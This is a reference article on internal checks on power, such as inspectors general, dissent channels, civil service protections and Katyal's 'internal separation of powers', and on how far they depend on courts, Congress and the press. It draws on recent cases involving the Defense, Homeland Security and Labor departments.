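# Internal checks on power and their dependence on courts, legislatures and the press

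## What an internal check is and what enforces it

An internal check is an office, rule or protected group inside an organization that can inform on, delay or block the organization's leaders. Government departments have auditors, lawyers and career staff whom a minister cannot easily dismiss, and companies have compliance officers and audit committees. An outside enforcer is a body that can expose or punish the leaders and that they do not control, such as a court, a legislature, a regulator or a newspaper. Some scholars hold that well-designed offices can restrain a leader largely by themselves, while others think leaders respect such offices mainly because a judge, a legislative committee or a reporter may get involved later.

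A much-studied American example is the inspector general, who audits and investigates a federal agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. Congress set up the system in the Inspector General Act of 1978. According to *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (Garvey, 2021), a legal analysis from the Congressional Research Service, the Act covered more than 70 of these officials.

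### A finding against a secretary

On March 15, 2025, United States forces struck Houthi forces in Yemen. About two hours earlier, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had used his personal phone to post operational details of the strikes to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat's 19 members included the editor of *The Atlantic*. The magazine left the details out of its first article, on March 24. Several officials from the chat, including Hegseth, then said publicly that nothing in it was classified, and on March 26 the magazine printed the details. The same day, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee and its senior minority member asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate.

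Steven Stebbins, the acting inspector general, investigated for about eight months. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. The department handed over only some of his messages because others had auto-deleted, so the investigators relied in part on the transcript in *The Atlantic*. On December 2 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) concluded that some of the information Hegseth sent matched an email that the military command for the region had classified as secret. It accepted that Hegseth, as the department's highest classification authority, could decide that the material did not need to be classified. But department rules forbid staff to conduct official business on a personal phone or to send nonpublic information through an unapproved app, and he had done both. The office also found that he and his staff had not kept the messages as federal law requires.

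Stebbins addressed the report to Secretary of Defense Hegseth, whose conduct it described. Its only recommendation concerned how the regional command marks paragraphs in classified documents, and a companion report called for better training of senior officials. The findings about the phone and the records led to no recommendation about Hegseth himself. According to NPR's *Pentagon watchdog finds Hegseth risked the safety of U.S. forces* (2025), the chief Pentagon spokesman said the findings absolved Hegseth.

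An inspector general can do little about a reply like that, because he cannot suspend a secretary, fine him or take away his phone. The President can dismiss a secretary, Congress can call him to testify or impeach him, and newspapers can keep reporting the matter to voters. From December 2 onward, it was up to them whether Hegseth would face any consequences for the finding.

The case had also depended on outsiders up to that point. Journalists exposed the chat and supplied part of the evidence, and senators asked for the inquiry. Hegseth had promised to overhaul the inspector general process, yet he let the investigation finish. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, argues that he did so because the affair was too embarrassing to defend and the request came from both parties. This is a guess about motive, though it fits the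 sequence of events.

### The five parts of a check

Dividing the check into parts makes the case easier to compare with others. An official needs five things to restrain a leader, and different people supply them.

| Part | What it means | Who supplies it for an inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Seeing the records and witnesses that would reveal misconduct | Congress grants it by statute; the agency has to deliver it |
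| Power to delay or block | Holding up a leader's act until someone settles the objection | Almost nobody |
| Security of tenure | Keeping the job after an unwelcome finding | Congress demands notice and reasons; the President decides |
| Route for escalation | A channel past the leader to someone stronger | Congress and the Attorney General, as recipients |
| Sanction | A cost that falls on the leader | The President, Congress, prosecutors and courts, the press |

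The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* gives an inspector general a right to timely access to all of the agency's records that relate to its programs. He can subpoena documents from private people and firms, and a federal court will enforce the subpoena, but he may not subpoena documents from a federal agency. If the agency unreasonably refuses him access, his statutory remedy is to report the refusal to the agency's own head.

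Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, followed this procedure to its end. He wrote to Secretary Kristi Noem about blocked records on December 19, 2025. The department's general counsel answered on January 30 with conditions that Cuffari believed had no basis in the statute. On March 2, 2026, he wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work. His letter, which Senator Gary Peters attached to one of his own, Peters (2026), listed 11 refusals, including one over a database that investigators wanted for a criminal case with national security implications. Noem denied blocking him and said he only had to explain what he needed.

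Inspectors general are weakest in their power to delay or block. Garvey writes that they "can neither compel nor prohibit agency activity". An agency head must decide what to do about an audit recommendation within six months and complete the action within twelve months of the audit. If the agency head misses the second deadline, the inspector general notes it in a semiannual report. Some other internal checks have far more of this power. A lawyer whose signature a program needs, or a budget officer who must release its money, can stop the program by not acting.

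Tenure protection allows a superior to dismiss an official only for specified reasons and by a set procedure. Inspectors general are protected by a procedure, but there is no real limit on the reasons for removing them. Under the U.S. Code, the President can remove one after giving both houses of Congress written reasons 30 days ahead. A 2022 amendment requires those reasons to be detailed and specific to the case, but Congress does not vote on the removal. Executive Functions calls these protections "super-thin" and counts around 20 inspectors general whom President Trump fired or removed in his second term.

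Inspectors general are better protected against the agency head, who supervises them but is not allowed to stop an audit or investigation. Homeland Security is an exception, since its secretary can end an inquiry on national security and similar grounds if she gives written reasons, which then go to Congress. Cuffari reported that Noem had asked him for a list of all pending matters so she could consider using this power.

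An inspector general who finds an especially serious problem must tell the agency head at once, even when the head is the person under investigation. Under the U.S. Code, the head then has seven days to pass the report to Congress, and may add comments but cannot alter it. Evidence of a federal crime goes to the Attorney General, who serves the same President as the agency head. Recommendations also go directly to the relevant committees and, within three days, onto the inspector general's website unless another law forbids disclosure. These rules make it hard for an agency head to suppress a finding.

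A second case concerning sanctions involves an official who left office during the investigation. In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Labor began investigating Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer after an anonymous complaint. His staff interviewed 53 current and former employees and reviewed more than 500 documents, images and videos. She resigned on April 20, the day before her scheduled interview, and her lawyer then declined to make her available. In its *Report of Investigation* (2026), dated September 3, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that she and four subordinates broke department policy on matters from harassment to unreported gifts. The office sent the report to the Acting Secretary "for such action as he deems appropriate". According to a response quoted in Axios' *Trump's ex-Labor secretary drank on the job, misused funds, watchdog says*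 (2026), the investigation found no violations of law.

All five had left by then, and the office wrote that their departures did not result from its findings. Executive Functions credited the inquiry, while it was still open, with forcing out the Secretary's chief of staff and his deputy. Both accounts can be true, because an open investigation may make an official a liability to her superiors long before there are any findings. Her superiors still decide whether she has become one.

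### What courts, legislatures and the press can do

Legislative oversight means a legislature's inquiries into how the executive uses its powers and money. Members of Congress can write letters, hold hearings, issue subpoenas, cut budgets, refuse to confirm nominees and, at the extreme, impeach. Most oversight uses the milder measures, and much of it starts with something a member has read in the news.

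For example, on November 14, 2025, Elliott, Kaplan and Mierjeski (2025) reported in *Firm Tied to Kristi Noem Secretly Got Money* that a company with close ties to Noem had received money from a $220 million Homeland Security advertising campaign. The department had cited an emergency at the border to avoid competitive bidding. Five days later, Senator Peter Welch asked Cuffari to investigate. After Cuffari complained of obstruction, Welch and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to ask how the department's conduct was affecting any such inquiry.

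By then Noem had been dismissed. Executive Functions connects her dismissal with the campaign and says that members of both parties at her last hearing were angry about the contracts and the obstruction. The essay also raises the possibility that the watchdog succeeded because the White House already wanted her gone. If so, the episode is weak evidence that an inspector general can restrain a leader whose superior is content with her.

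How hard Congress pushes depends on who runs it. Bardella (2026), in *THE REPORT*, a newsletter sympathetic to the Democrats, describes the weeks after voters gave the party both chambers in November 2026. Robert Garcia, the incoming chairman of the House Oversight Committee, promised subpoenas. The White House counsel warned him that these "may cross the line into blatant criminality", and the President ordered the Justice Department to investigate Democrats for threatening his allies. The Attorney General soon softened the administration's threats. Still, outside enforcers can also fear the leader, which makes them less likely to act.

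Courts have the strongest powers. A judge can order a firm to hand over documents, declare an official act void, reinstate a wrongly dismissed employee, or send someone to prison. But judges can act only when someone with a legal right to sue does so or a prosecutor brings charges, and federal prosecutors answer to the Attorney General. Judges also rely on executive officials to carry out their orders.

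Reporters can't compel anyone to act, but they can inform the public, and for that they usually need an insider to talk. Insiders who do so risk losing their jobs. Witnesses in the Labor Department case said that after the *New York Post* ran a story about Chavez-DeRemer on January 9, 2026, her two top aides hunted for the source and told staff that they had advised her to dismiss three suspects. The department put both aides on leave two days after the story appeared, before anyone lost a job over it. If the aides had stayed and the three had been dismissed, other potential sources would have had more reason to keep quiet.

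### A rule for when a leader gives way

A small formula helps to keep these pieces apart. It is a device of this reference, with no claim to measure anything. Call it an override when a leader ignores, bypasses, dismisses or abolishes an internal check. Let *G* be what the leader gains by the override. Let *q* be the chance that outsiders learn of it and act, and *S* the sanction they then impose. Let *L* be the internal cost of override, meaning the delay, lost expertise, resignations and refusals that follow inside the organization whatever outsiders do. The leader respects the check when

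*G* < *qS* + *L*.

The product *qS* is the outside penalty. All the quantities except *q* are in the same arbitrary units, and they stand for the leader's expectations, which may be wrong.

Suppose that *G* = 10, *q* = 0.3, *S* = 40 and *L* = 4. The outside penalty is 0.3 × 40 = 12. A leader who overrides the check therefore loses 12 + 4 = 16 and gains only 10, so the check holds. Without the outsiders, *q* = 0, so the loss drops to 4 and the leader overrides the check. If *L* were 12, though, the check would hold even without outsiders, since 12 is more than 10.

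Outsiders need not be very reliable for this to work. With *S* = 40 and *L* = 4, any *q* above 0.15 is enough. *q* combines the chance that outsiders find out with the chance that they act once they know. In the Signal case, the first was close to certain after March 24, 2025, and only the second was in doubt. An inspector general mostly affects the first. He can make concealment hard, but *q* will still be low if the people who read his reports do nothing.

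The example is too simple because it keeps *L* at 4 when the outsiders vanish, and some of the internal cost may come from them. An employee may refuse an order because she expects a court to protect her, or resign because she expects a newspaper to print her reasons. Without the court and the newspaper, *L* could shrink along with *q*. But a leader who needs scarce experts to get anything done faces a cost that doesn't come from a court. The size of *L* when nobody outside can act therefore depends on the organization. The success of Neal Katyal's proposal to build rival offices and protected staff into the executive branch depends partly on whether good design can make *L* large even then.

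The question matters especially for artificial intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A sole AGI developer is a company or state project that has AGI while no rival has anything comparable. If such a developer could hide its conduct from courts, legislators and reporters, or grow too powerful for them to punish, *q* or *S* would fall toward zero, and its leaders would have only *L* to weigh against what they stood to gain.

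## The case for rival offices and protected staff as checks in their own right

*Internal Separation of Powers* (Katyal 2006) starts from the view that Congress had stopped checking the president. Within a week of the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress authorized the use of military force, and it soon passed the PATRIOT Act, which widened the powers of police and intelligence agencies. President George W. Bush decided how to detain terrorism suspects, set up military commissions to try some of them, and concluded that the Third Geneva Convention, the treaty on prisoners of war, did not apply to Taliban and Al Qaeda detainees. For years Congress neither approved nor forbade these decisions.

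Katyal, a Georgetown law professor and lead counsel in a Supreme Court case against the commissions, blamed the rules as much as the politicians. Until 1983, Congress could cancel many executive decisions by a vote that needed no presidential signature. The Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" that year, so Congress must now pass a bill to reverse the president and, if he vetoes it, override him with two-thirds majorities in both houses. A president can therefore read new powers into a vague statute, rely on judges to defer to his reading, and threaten to veto any correction. Katyal called this a "ratchet-and-lock scheme". In 2005 the White House made such a threat when three senior Republican senators tried to regulate detention and trials at Guantánamo Bay. The senators ended up with a ban on certain forms of torture, and in exchange Congress took away the courts' power to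 hear some of the detainees' claims. Party loyalty weakens Congress further whenever one party holds both it and the presidency.

Katyal still regarded a vigorous Congress as the best check. As a "second-best" he proposed dividing the executive against itself, in rivalries he called "executive v. executive". He saw value in a unitary executive, one the president fully controls. His design let the president overrule every check, but aimed to make doing so difficult.

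### How each mechanism raises the cost

Katyal begins with departments whose responsibilities overlap. If the State and Defense Departments both have a say over the treatment of prisoners, officials with different missions will debate the question before it reaches the president. An adviser who wants him to disregard an objection must then overcome opposition from a department with its own experts.

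Presidents can gain from this too. Katyal drew on the political scientist Richard Neustadt's comparison of Franklin Roosevelt and Dwight Eisenhower. Roosevelt deliberately gave subordinates incomplete and overlapping authority, and so much information reached him that aides who had spent days uncovering a story would find he already knew it. Eisenhower ran a tidier system and tended to learn the details last. If Neustadt was right, a president who shuts out a rival department will be less well informed, even if no court intervenes. That loss is part of *L*, the internal cost of override, but it only deters a president who wants to hear bad news.

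The White House can also avoid disagreement by leaving out the departments that might object. Katyal therefore wanted a statute requiring it, time permitting, to consult the relevant departments before acting. Army specialists in the law of war and the State Department's treaty lawyers, for example, could comment on any new reading of the Geneva Conventions. The president could reject their advice, but he would have to wait for it first, and it would be in writing.

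Advice is worth little if the adviser fears for her career. Katyal's model for protecting advisers was the Foreign Service, the corps of American diplomats. Under a 1980 law, selection boards with at least two outside members rank officers for promotion based only on written evaluations. An officer keeps her rank when she changes posts, but she must leave if she is not promoted within a set number of years.

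The ordinary civil service protects people against dismissal, but political appointees dominate the top of most agencies and often decide who gets promoted. Katyal thought the best officials cared more about getting an exciting new job than about keeping their current one, so a leader could still punish dissenters by keeping them where they were. The number of political appointees had also grown. The Defense Department had 12 presidential appointees who needed Senate confirmation in 1947 and 44 in 1999. When independent boards decide promotions, a leader can't quietly punish people by holding them back and is left with cruder methods, which colleagues are more likely to notice.

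The Foreign Service also had the Dissent Channel, which Secretary of State William Rogers set up in 1971 because he believed that contrary views were not reaching him. As Katyal described it in 2006, an officer in any embassy could send a message disagreeing with the ambassador or other senior officials. The message went to the department's Policy Planning Staff, which passed it to the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary and others involved in the matter. In most cases the department had to acknowledge the message within two days and answer its substance within two months. Officers could write anonymously, though many signed their names because the rules guarded against reprisals. The channel carries an objection past the dissenter's own superiors and makes it harder for a Secretary to claim later that nobody warned him.

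Katyal argued that dissent did not ruin careers, citing the 22 mid-level officers who won the Rivkin Award, a prize for dissent, between 1968 and 1992. All later rose into the Senior Foreign Service, and half became ambassadors. This is weak evidence, since prizewinners are the dissenters whom somebody chose to honor. Officers whose messages merely annoyed the Secretary may have fared worse, and Katyal acknowledged that some officers were afraid to use the channel.

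The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose head and deputies were all political appointees, decided legal disputes between departments and also advised the White House. Katyal thought nobody could do both jobs neutrally. He wanted to leave the advice to OLC and give the disputes to a new Director of Adjudication, who would have tenure protection and serve a four-year term that began in one presidential term and ended in the next. More officials could bring cases to the Director, perhaps including individual employees with a legal objection.

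A president who overruled the Director would be rejecting the reasoned opinion of someone with no client to please. The president would also have a reason to seek her approval, because Katyal expected judges to defer more readily to a decision that a neutral official had examined. In *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), a shorter version of the argument, Katyal urged judges to withhold deference from presidential readings of international law that had not passed through internal checks.

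Finally, Katyal wanted the president to notify Congress, with reasons, whenever he decided that a treaty on warfare did not apply to a conflict. Bush made his Geneva decision on February 7, 2002, and the public learned the basis for it two years later, from a leak. The president would also have to report to Congress each time he overruled the Director. Katyal had helped draft similar Justice Department regulations, under which the Attorney General could veto a special prosecutor's proposed action but had to tell Congress when he did. In the rule for when a leader gives way, reports raise *q*, the chance that outsiders learn of an override and act.

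### Katyal's own concessions

Katyal acknowledges that overlapping jurisdiction between State and Defense over much of the war on terror did not restrain the president, and he gives three reasons. Political officials could leave departments out, as when senior White House staff hid the final plan for military commissions from Secretary of State Colin Powell and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice. When they did consult the departments, political influence had compromised the advice. And OLC, which should have settled the legal disputes, had become an advocate. Katyal concluded that overlap provides "only an architecture to enable internal checks", which presidential influence will defeat unless there are other safeguards.

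Much of the support Katyal adds for his proposal comes from outside the executive branch. He argues that a president would seldom overrule the Director, partly because of "fear of publicity and lack of expertise". Lack of expertise is an internal restraint, but publicity requires a press. He also relies on reports to Congress for much of the deterrent, although he turned to internal checks because Congress was failing.

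This is less circular than it looks, because his complaint was mainly that Congress could no longer legislate against a president, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A committee can hold a hearing or talk to reporters without that majority. He admitted that when one party controls everything, Congress might ignore even a full set of reports, though he expected elections every two years to give the reports some effect. He suggested that in such periods the minority party should be able to hold its own oversight hearings and appoint two ombudsmen to each agency to receive whistleblowers' complaints.

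Katyal himself raised the objection that Congress would also have to enact the design. He answered that broad design choices are sometimes easier to pass than specific policies. A specific policy stalls because organized interests know what they stand to lose. A reorganization affects so many groups in so many ways that each can find something to like, and none can easily work out its losses. He pointed to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, the most sweeping change to the executive branch in half a century, which Congress passed while neglecting the legal side of the war on terror.

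The example does not prove enough. As Katyal complained later in the same essay, the Act weakened job protections for about 170,000 federal workers, a change the administration had argued for. Congress could therefore pass a sweeping design that gave the president more control, but one that gave him less would still face a veto. Katyal offered a partial remedy, though only for the minority hearings. Congress could pass that reform at once and delay its start until 2009, when Bush would be out of office. Lawmakers have more reason to restrain the presidency when they do not know which party will hold it, so the same delay might help the rest of the design.

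### The replies of Magill and Yoo

In *Can Process Cure Substance?* (2006), Elizabeth Magill denied that a shortage of internal argument had produced the policies Katyal disliked. She agreed that the White House had made some decisions, including the order on military commissions, in an unusually closed way. But the Geneva decision followed a thorough debate, and Magill wrote that those who disagreed had been able to say so and "just lost." When OLC circulated a draft opinion, the State Department's legal adviser, William Taft, replied with a forty-page memo calling its main factual assumptions and its legal analysis seriously flawed. He and John Yoo, the OLC deputy behind the draft, then exchanged several rounds of correspondence. Powell objected in writing, and the Attorney General took his request for reconsideration to the president, who sided with OLC.

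She found the same pattern in Congress. After the Supreme Court ruled against the commissions in Katyal's own case, Congress heard every view and then passed the Military Commissions Act of 2006, which largely followed the president's original plan. She argues that the two sides understood each other but wanted different things, so a better procedure for airing views would have changed little.

This is a serious objection to consultation and dissent channels, which provide only a hearing. It applies less directly to the proposed adjudicator. Taft had the information and access to top officials, but he could not block anything. One of Magill's own examples is an insider who could. Jack Goldsmith, who became head of OLC in 2003, withdrew one of its memos on interrogation and told the Defense Department not to rely on another. A Director of Adjudication would have had similar authority over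 the Geneva dispute. Yet Bush had heard Powell's case and rejected it, so he would probably have overruled the Director as well, and the only remaining consequence for him would have been a report to Congress.

Christopher Yoo (not the John Yoo of the Geneva memo) presents Katyal's essay as an attempt to limit executive discretion "without violating the Constitution" in *Can Interagency Dialogue Serve as the New Separation of Powers?*, a reply published the same day as Magill's. Yoo had co-written a defense of the unitary executive, which Katyal cites on the fear that inspectors general escape political control. Katyal thought there were good reasons to believe that the Constitution requires direct presidential control of a Director of Adjudication. If it does, Congress could not strengthen the check by removing the president's override, because courts might strike down the whole office.

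### Michaels's three rivals

Officials whose leaders cannot get the work done without them have more leverage than Magill's dissenters, who could only argue. In *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, the legal scholar Jon Michaels (2015) describes a division of power that already exists in ordinary domestic agencies and rests partly on this dependence. The agencies that grew up in the 1930s and 1940s wrote rules, enforced them and judged disputes under them, and so combined powers that the Constitution keeps apart. Over several decades, lawmakers and judges without any common plan built up the civil service and the public as rivals to the political appointees who ran these agencies.

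Michaels identifies three sources of strength for civil servants. The law protects them against politically motivated dismissal, so they can object without much fear. Political appointees need them because the appointees are too few, and often too inexperienced, to do the research, draft the rules or run the programs. And their training, their colleagues and the 1939 Hatch Act, which bars them from partisan campaigning, push them toward following the law and the evidence. Civil servants made up only about a tenth of the federal workforce in 1887 but more than nine-tenths by the end of Harry Truman's presidency in 1953, when nearly all of them had job protection.

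The rivalry does not depend on political disagreement. Michaels imagines an environmentally minded president and an equally committed head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The president still has to weigh pollution against the budget and other priorities, and the agency head will accept the resulting trade-offs. The career staff have only the agency's mission to think about, so they will keep pushing for it.

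Members of the public get their power from procedure. An agency must announce a proposed rule, take comments and respond to the important ones. Anyone can request its documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and people affected by a decision can often challenge it in court. Officials who know a memo may end up in a newspaper have a reason to be careful even before anyone requests it.

Michaels trusts these rivals more than he trusts Congress or the courts to provide everyday restraint. The civil servant who drafts a rule is there every day, while Congress concentrates on prominent matters. The executive branch also increasingly outnumbers the legislature, with about ten civilian employees for every legislative one early in the New Deal and nearly 44 by 2010.

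Michaels (2016), in *Of Constitutional Custodians and Regulatory Rivals*, calls the result a "largely self-regulating ecosystem" and makes the president, Congress and the courts its custodians. They must keep the contest among the three rivals going and prevent any of them from taking over, but they need not settle each dispute inside an agency. This is the strongest version of the view, because it leaves the daily checking to insiders and limits outsiders to preserving the contest.

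It is hard to tell how much maintenance these rivals need. In the 2015 article, Michaels described them as "spawned, nurtured, and sustained by Congress and the judiciary". Civil servants compile the record on which an agency bases a decision, and judges may strike the decision down if the record does not support it. He quotes another scholar, Gillian Metzger, who observes that judges often look harder at a decision when career staff objected to it. An agency head therefore worries about an awkward memo from a staff scientist partly because a judge may read it. Michaels also cites cases in which leaders went ahead despite staff resistance. Leaders of the Food and Drug Administration overruled their career employees on selling an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, and the head of the EPA acted against his legal and scientific advisers on global warming.

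Agency leaders can also change who the rivals are. Michaels warns that they have been handing work to private contractors, which sidelines civil servants and turns some members of the public from critics into business partners. Shah (2017), in *Toward an Intra-Agency Separation of Powers*, makes the related criticism that each of Michaels's three groups is relatively unable to defend its territory against the other two. If the civil service cannot stop an agency head from outsourcing its work, the ecosystem is not regulating itself, and a custodian has to step in.

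*De-Privatizing Our Public Philosophy*, from the legal blog Take Care's symposium on a later book by Michaels, points out that his reforms assume presidents and legislators will accept being custodians when they are used to being captains. In *The Politics of Administrative Reform*, another contributor doubts that judges will fill the gap, because they tend to be bad at understanding how other institutions work internally. In *Complexity as Constraint*, a reply to the original article, Rodríguez (2015) raises the possibility that a general distrust of government is discrediting the civil service that is supposed to do the checking.

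In *Concluding Thoughts on Constitutional Coup*, published by Take Care, Michaels accepts that voters may not pay for enough rivalry inside government. He argues that the Constitution should require it, much as courts must provide lawyers for poor defendants whether or not voters like the expense. Judges would then be ultimately responsible for securing the internal checks.

### What the mechanisms do without backing

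Some of these effects do not depend on outside institutions. Overlapping departments and dissent messages put objections in front of a leader, who may change course because an objection is right. Consultation, public comment and adjudication also slow decisions down. Michaels notes that appointees work under pressure from a president with a limited term, so a delay of some months can be a real setback for them. But Katyal's consultation rule applies only when time permits, so a leader who decides for himself what counts as an emergency can avoid the delay.

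These mechanisms also create records. Taft's memo existed whether or not anyone acted on it, and a written objection may make an official hesitate to sign the order. Apart from that hesitation, a record restrains a leader only if someone with power over him might read it.

Job protection depends on enforcement. A civil servant who loses her post can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency, but the appeal helps her only if her department has to obey the result. A leader can also neglect the legal duties to consult, to release documents and to report an override if nobody enforces them. When ten immigration agents believed that an order from the Secretary of Homeland Security conflicted with their statutory duties, they sued her, and in 2013 a federal court held that they had the right to bring the case.

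The leader's need for expert staff depends less on outsiders. Without outsiders, though, it restrains him only if delay, lost information and staff resistance together hurt him more than the override helps him. Katyal called his checks "modest" and did not claim that they could restrain a leader alone. Michaels comes closer to claiming this, but the civil servants in his account can resist largely because the law protects their jobs.

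## The case that internal checks draw their force from outside

Katyal had called his design for internal checks second-best. In *Political Checks on a Politicized Presidency*, Howell (2006), a political scientist at the University of Chicago, ranked them lower, as "likely fifth-best options" behind Congress, the courts, the public and even international organizations. He thought Katyal had underrated Congress and expected too much of officials who work for the president.

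### Howell's ranking

Katyal took the shortage of legislation on the war on terror as a sign that Congress had given up. Howell pointed out that members who support a president's actions also pass no laws against them. Vague statutes raise the same doubt, since Congress mostly passes them when it shares the president's outlook. Katyal had no separate measure of what members wanted, which he would have needed to tell agreement from surrender.

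Congress can also influence a president without legislating. Hearings, investigations and public criticism make a policy more damaging politically, and Howell listed six matters on which Bush took an extreme position and then backed down when critics objected. They included the subpoena power of the 9/11 Commission and the plan to let a Dubai company run terminals at American ports. Howell also quoted the political scientist David Mayhew on the Vietnam War. An uprising in Congress during the Tet Offensive, the communist attacks of 1968, produced no law, but Mayhew thought it contributed to President Johnson's decision to stop escalating.

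In a statistical study of half a century of American foreign policy, Howell and his colleague Jon Pevehouse also found that presidents who face strong, unified opponents in Congress use military force less often, are less likely to respond to a given foreign crisis with force, and take longer to launch an operation. Troop deployments are hard to hide, so these results apply mainly to acts that Congress can see.

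The same data show that a president with wide support in Congress has considerable freedom to use force, and Bush had that support for much of his time in office. Howell admitted that this partly supports Katyal, but he replied that voters can replace members of Congress every two years. He put more hope in the Democrats winning both chambers than in any of Katyal's reforms. That hope is reasonable in an election year, but an election does little for anyone affected by a decision before then. If the president's party wins, the fifth-best option may be one of the few left.

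Howell had no comparable data on internal checks, so his case against them rests on argument. Presidents and Congress fight over how to staff and organize agencies, and presidents have two well-studied ways of getting around officials they distrust. They can fill posts with people who agree with them and move important decisions into the White House.

Even overlapping departments may be a product of this fight. Howell asked readers to imagine Dwight Eisenhower's position in 1953, after Democratic presidents had spent twenty years filling the agencies with their own appointees. Dismantling an agency is difficult, so a new president may prefer to build another beside it and staff it with people he trusts. Katyal saw overlap as a way to bring the president more views, but in Howell's example a president creates it to avoid some of them. Howell did not show that any particular overlap began this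 way. His broader point, which doesn't depend on the history, was that Katyal had given no reason why a president who hears from several departments would not favor the one that agrees with him.

Members of Congress are harder for the president to avoid. They have their own voters, election dates, staff and constitutional powers, and the president cannot dismiss them. Howell concluded that they can challenge him in ways that no official can, however well the law insulates the official from politics.

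Later research on Congress mostly supports Howell. Using new data, Selin (2023) concluded in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although he considers Congress poorly designed for the job. But a committee can't hold a hearing on a program that nobody has told it about, and neither study shows how well Congress would do without informants inside the agencies. Howell's ranking also leaves this out, because it treats the checks as alternatives.

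### How outside force reaches an insider

In *The Interdependent Relationship Between Internal and External Separation of Powers*, Metzger (2009) argues that internal and external checks reinforce each other. If she is right, it makes little sense to rank them, because the strength of each depends partly on the other. Courts, legislatures and the press strengthen insiders' checks through several channels, which fail under different conditions.

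Outside bodies support internal critics most directly by protecting their jobs. If a department unlawfully dismisses a civil servant, the Merit Systems Protection Board can order it to take her back, and a federal appeals court can review the board's decision. In *Toward Internal Separation of Powers*, Katyal supported job protection partly so that civil servants could report wrongdoing without fear of retaliation. Much of this protection works without an appeal, because a superior who expects to lose one may leave a critic alone. But the president appoints the board's members, so only the appeals court is fully outside the executive branch.

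Judges also give agencies a reason to listen to their own experts, since a judge may read an expert's memo when someone challenges the decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges can set a rule aside as arbitrary if the agency cannot explain why it departed from its own scientists' evidence, and the agency then has to start again.

This channel is much weaker in national security. *Stochastic Constraint* (Katyal, 2013) observes that judges have no daily intelligence briefings and no foreign policy staff. Katyal writes that for almost all of American history, the government hardly ever lost a war powers case in the Supreme Court during an armed conflict. President Reagan was sued over his support for El Salvador's government and for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Fifty-four members of Congress sued to stop the first President Bush from starting the 1991 Gulf War without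 their approval, and President Clinton was sued over air strikes in the Kosovo war. Courts have routinely let such operations stand because they considered the question political or the plaintiffs had no legal right to sue. Even a good expert memo against a military operation therefore has little value in court.

Congress can strengthen insiders through its control of funding. It decides how much money an internal check receives, which limits how many staff an auditor can hire and how much they can audit. It can also withhold funds from a program until the department answers an objection, which gives the officials who raised the objection leverage. But Congress can just as easily underfund an office it dislikes.

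The Senate's power to confirm appointees helps insiders less directly. A president who fires a Senate-confirmed official needs a successor the senators will accept, and they may use the confirmation hearing to ask why the last one left. The president can delay this by leaving an acting official in charge, but acting officials are not always compliant. Stebbins, for example, was only acting inspector general when he reported on Hegseth.

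A duty to report to Congress lets an insider tell her superiors that she will have to describe the matter in writing to a committee they do not control. If the committee never follows up, her superiors will soon stop worrying about the reports.

When the formal channels are closed, an insider can still talk to a reporter. Katyal accepts that leaks restrain presidents but thinks they are a bad way to do it. An official who leaks secrets breaks an oath, the leak may be incomplete, and colleagues who suspect each other of leaking work together less well. Leaks are also unpredictable, so a leader may take the risk.

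Metzger is especially interested in whether judges should connect internal and external checks, and she finds that separation-of-powers doctrine has generally failed to do so. Katyal's proposal would connect them by having judges withhold deference from legal interpretations that bypassed internal review. A president who left out the State Department's lawyers would then be more likely to lose in court, which would give those lawyers more influence without any new formal power.

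Metzger later took up a more ambitious idea in *The Constitutional Duty to Supervise* (2015). According to Law & Liberty's *We the Bureaucrats*, a hostile account, she holds that when Congress delegates complex decisions, it must also provide enough staff and expertise to carry them out faithfully. She even considers whether Congress might have to create internal checks, such as civil service protections, a step the critic calls "outlandish". The Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Lawyers have long used that duty to argue that he may dismiss subordinates, but Metzger would be using it to protect them from him.

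Judges show little sign of adopting the idea. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, quotes Metzger's complaint that the Supreme Court refuses to examine "systemic features of government operations" under the Constitution. If the Court will not examine how an agency supervises its staff, it is unlikely to order Congress to build a better system.

### How insiders set outsiders in motion

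*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine an agency's work themselves, looking for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let other people complain, and then wait for complaints. The paper argues that Congress prefers fire alarms. A committee that looks negligent may therefore just not have received a complaint.

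The preference for complaints over patrols is easy to understand. Patrols use staff time on agencies where nothing is wrong, while a complaint usually comes with some evidence and a voter who cares about the result.

Complaints about an agency usually come from outside it. A company that loses a license knows about the loss and has reason to complain. The targets of a secret program may never learn that it exists, and in that case Congress will hear of it only if someone inside the agency speaks up. Inspectors general and dissenting lawyers therefore matter most to Congress when the public can see little of what an agency does.

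The press has the same difficulty because, Katyal writes, reporters and advocacy groups depend on officials for information about national security and so mostly react after a president has acted. He therefore calls them a "third-best" constraint, just below his internal checks. Howell ranked the public well above those checks, but an angry public also needs someone to tell it what the government has done.

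Information can pass back and forth several times, as it did among reporters, senators and Cuffari over Homeland Security's advertising campaign. But a warning is useful only if a legislator responds. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that political scientists know much more about the procedures for controlling agencies than about how individual legislators decide to step in. Yet those procedures occasionally fail unless a legislator does step in. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) write that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, and that their chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents. This suggests that an insider's warning will get less attention if no organized group or bloc of voters cares about the subject.

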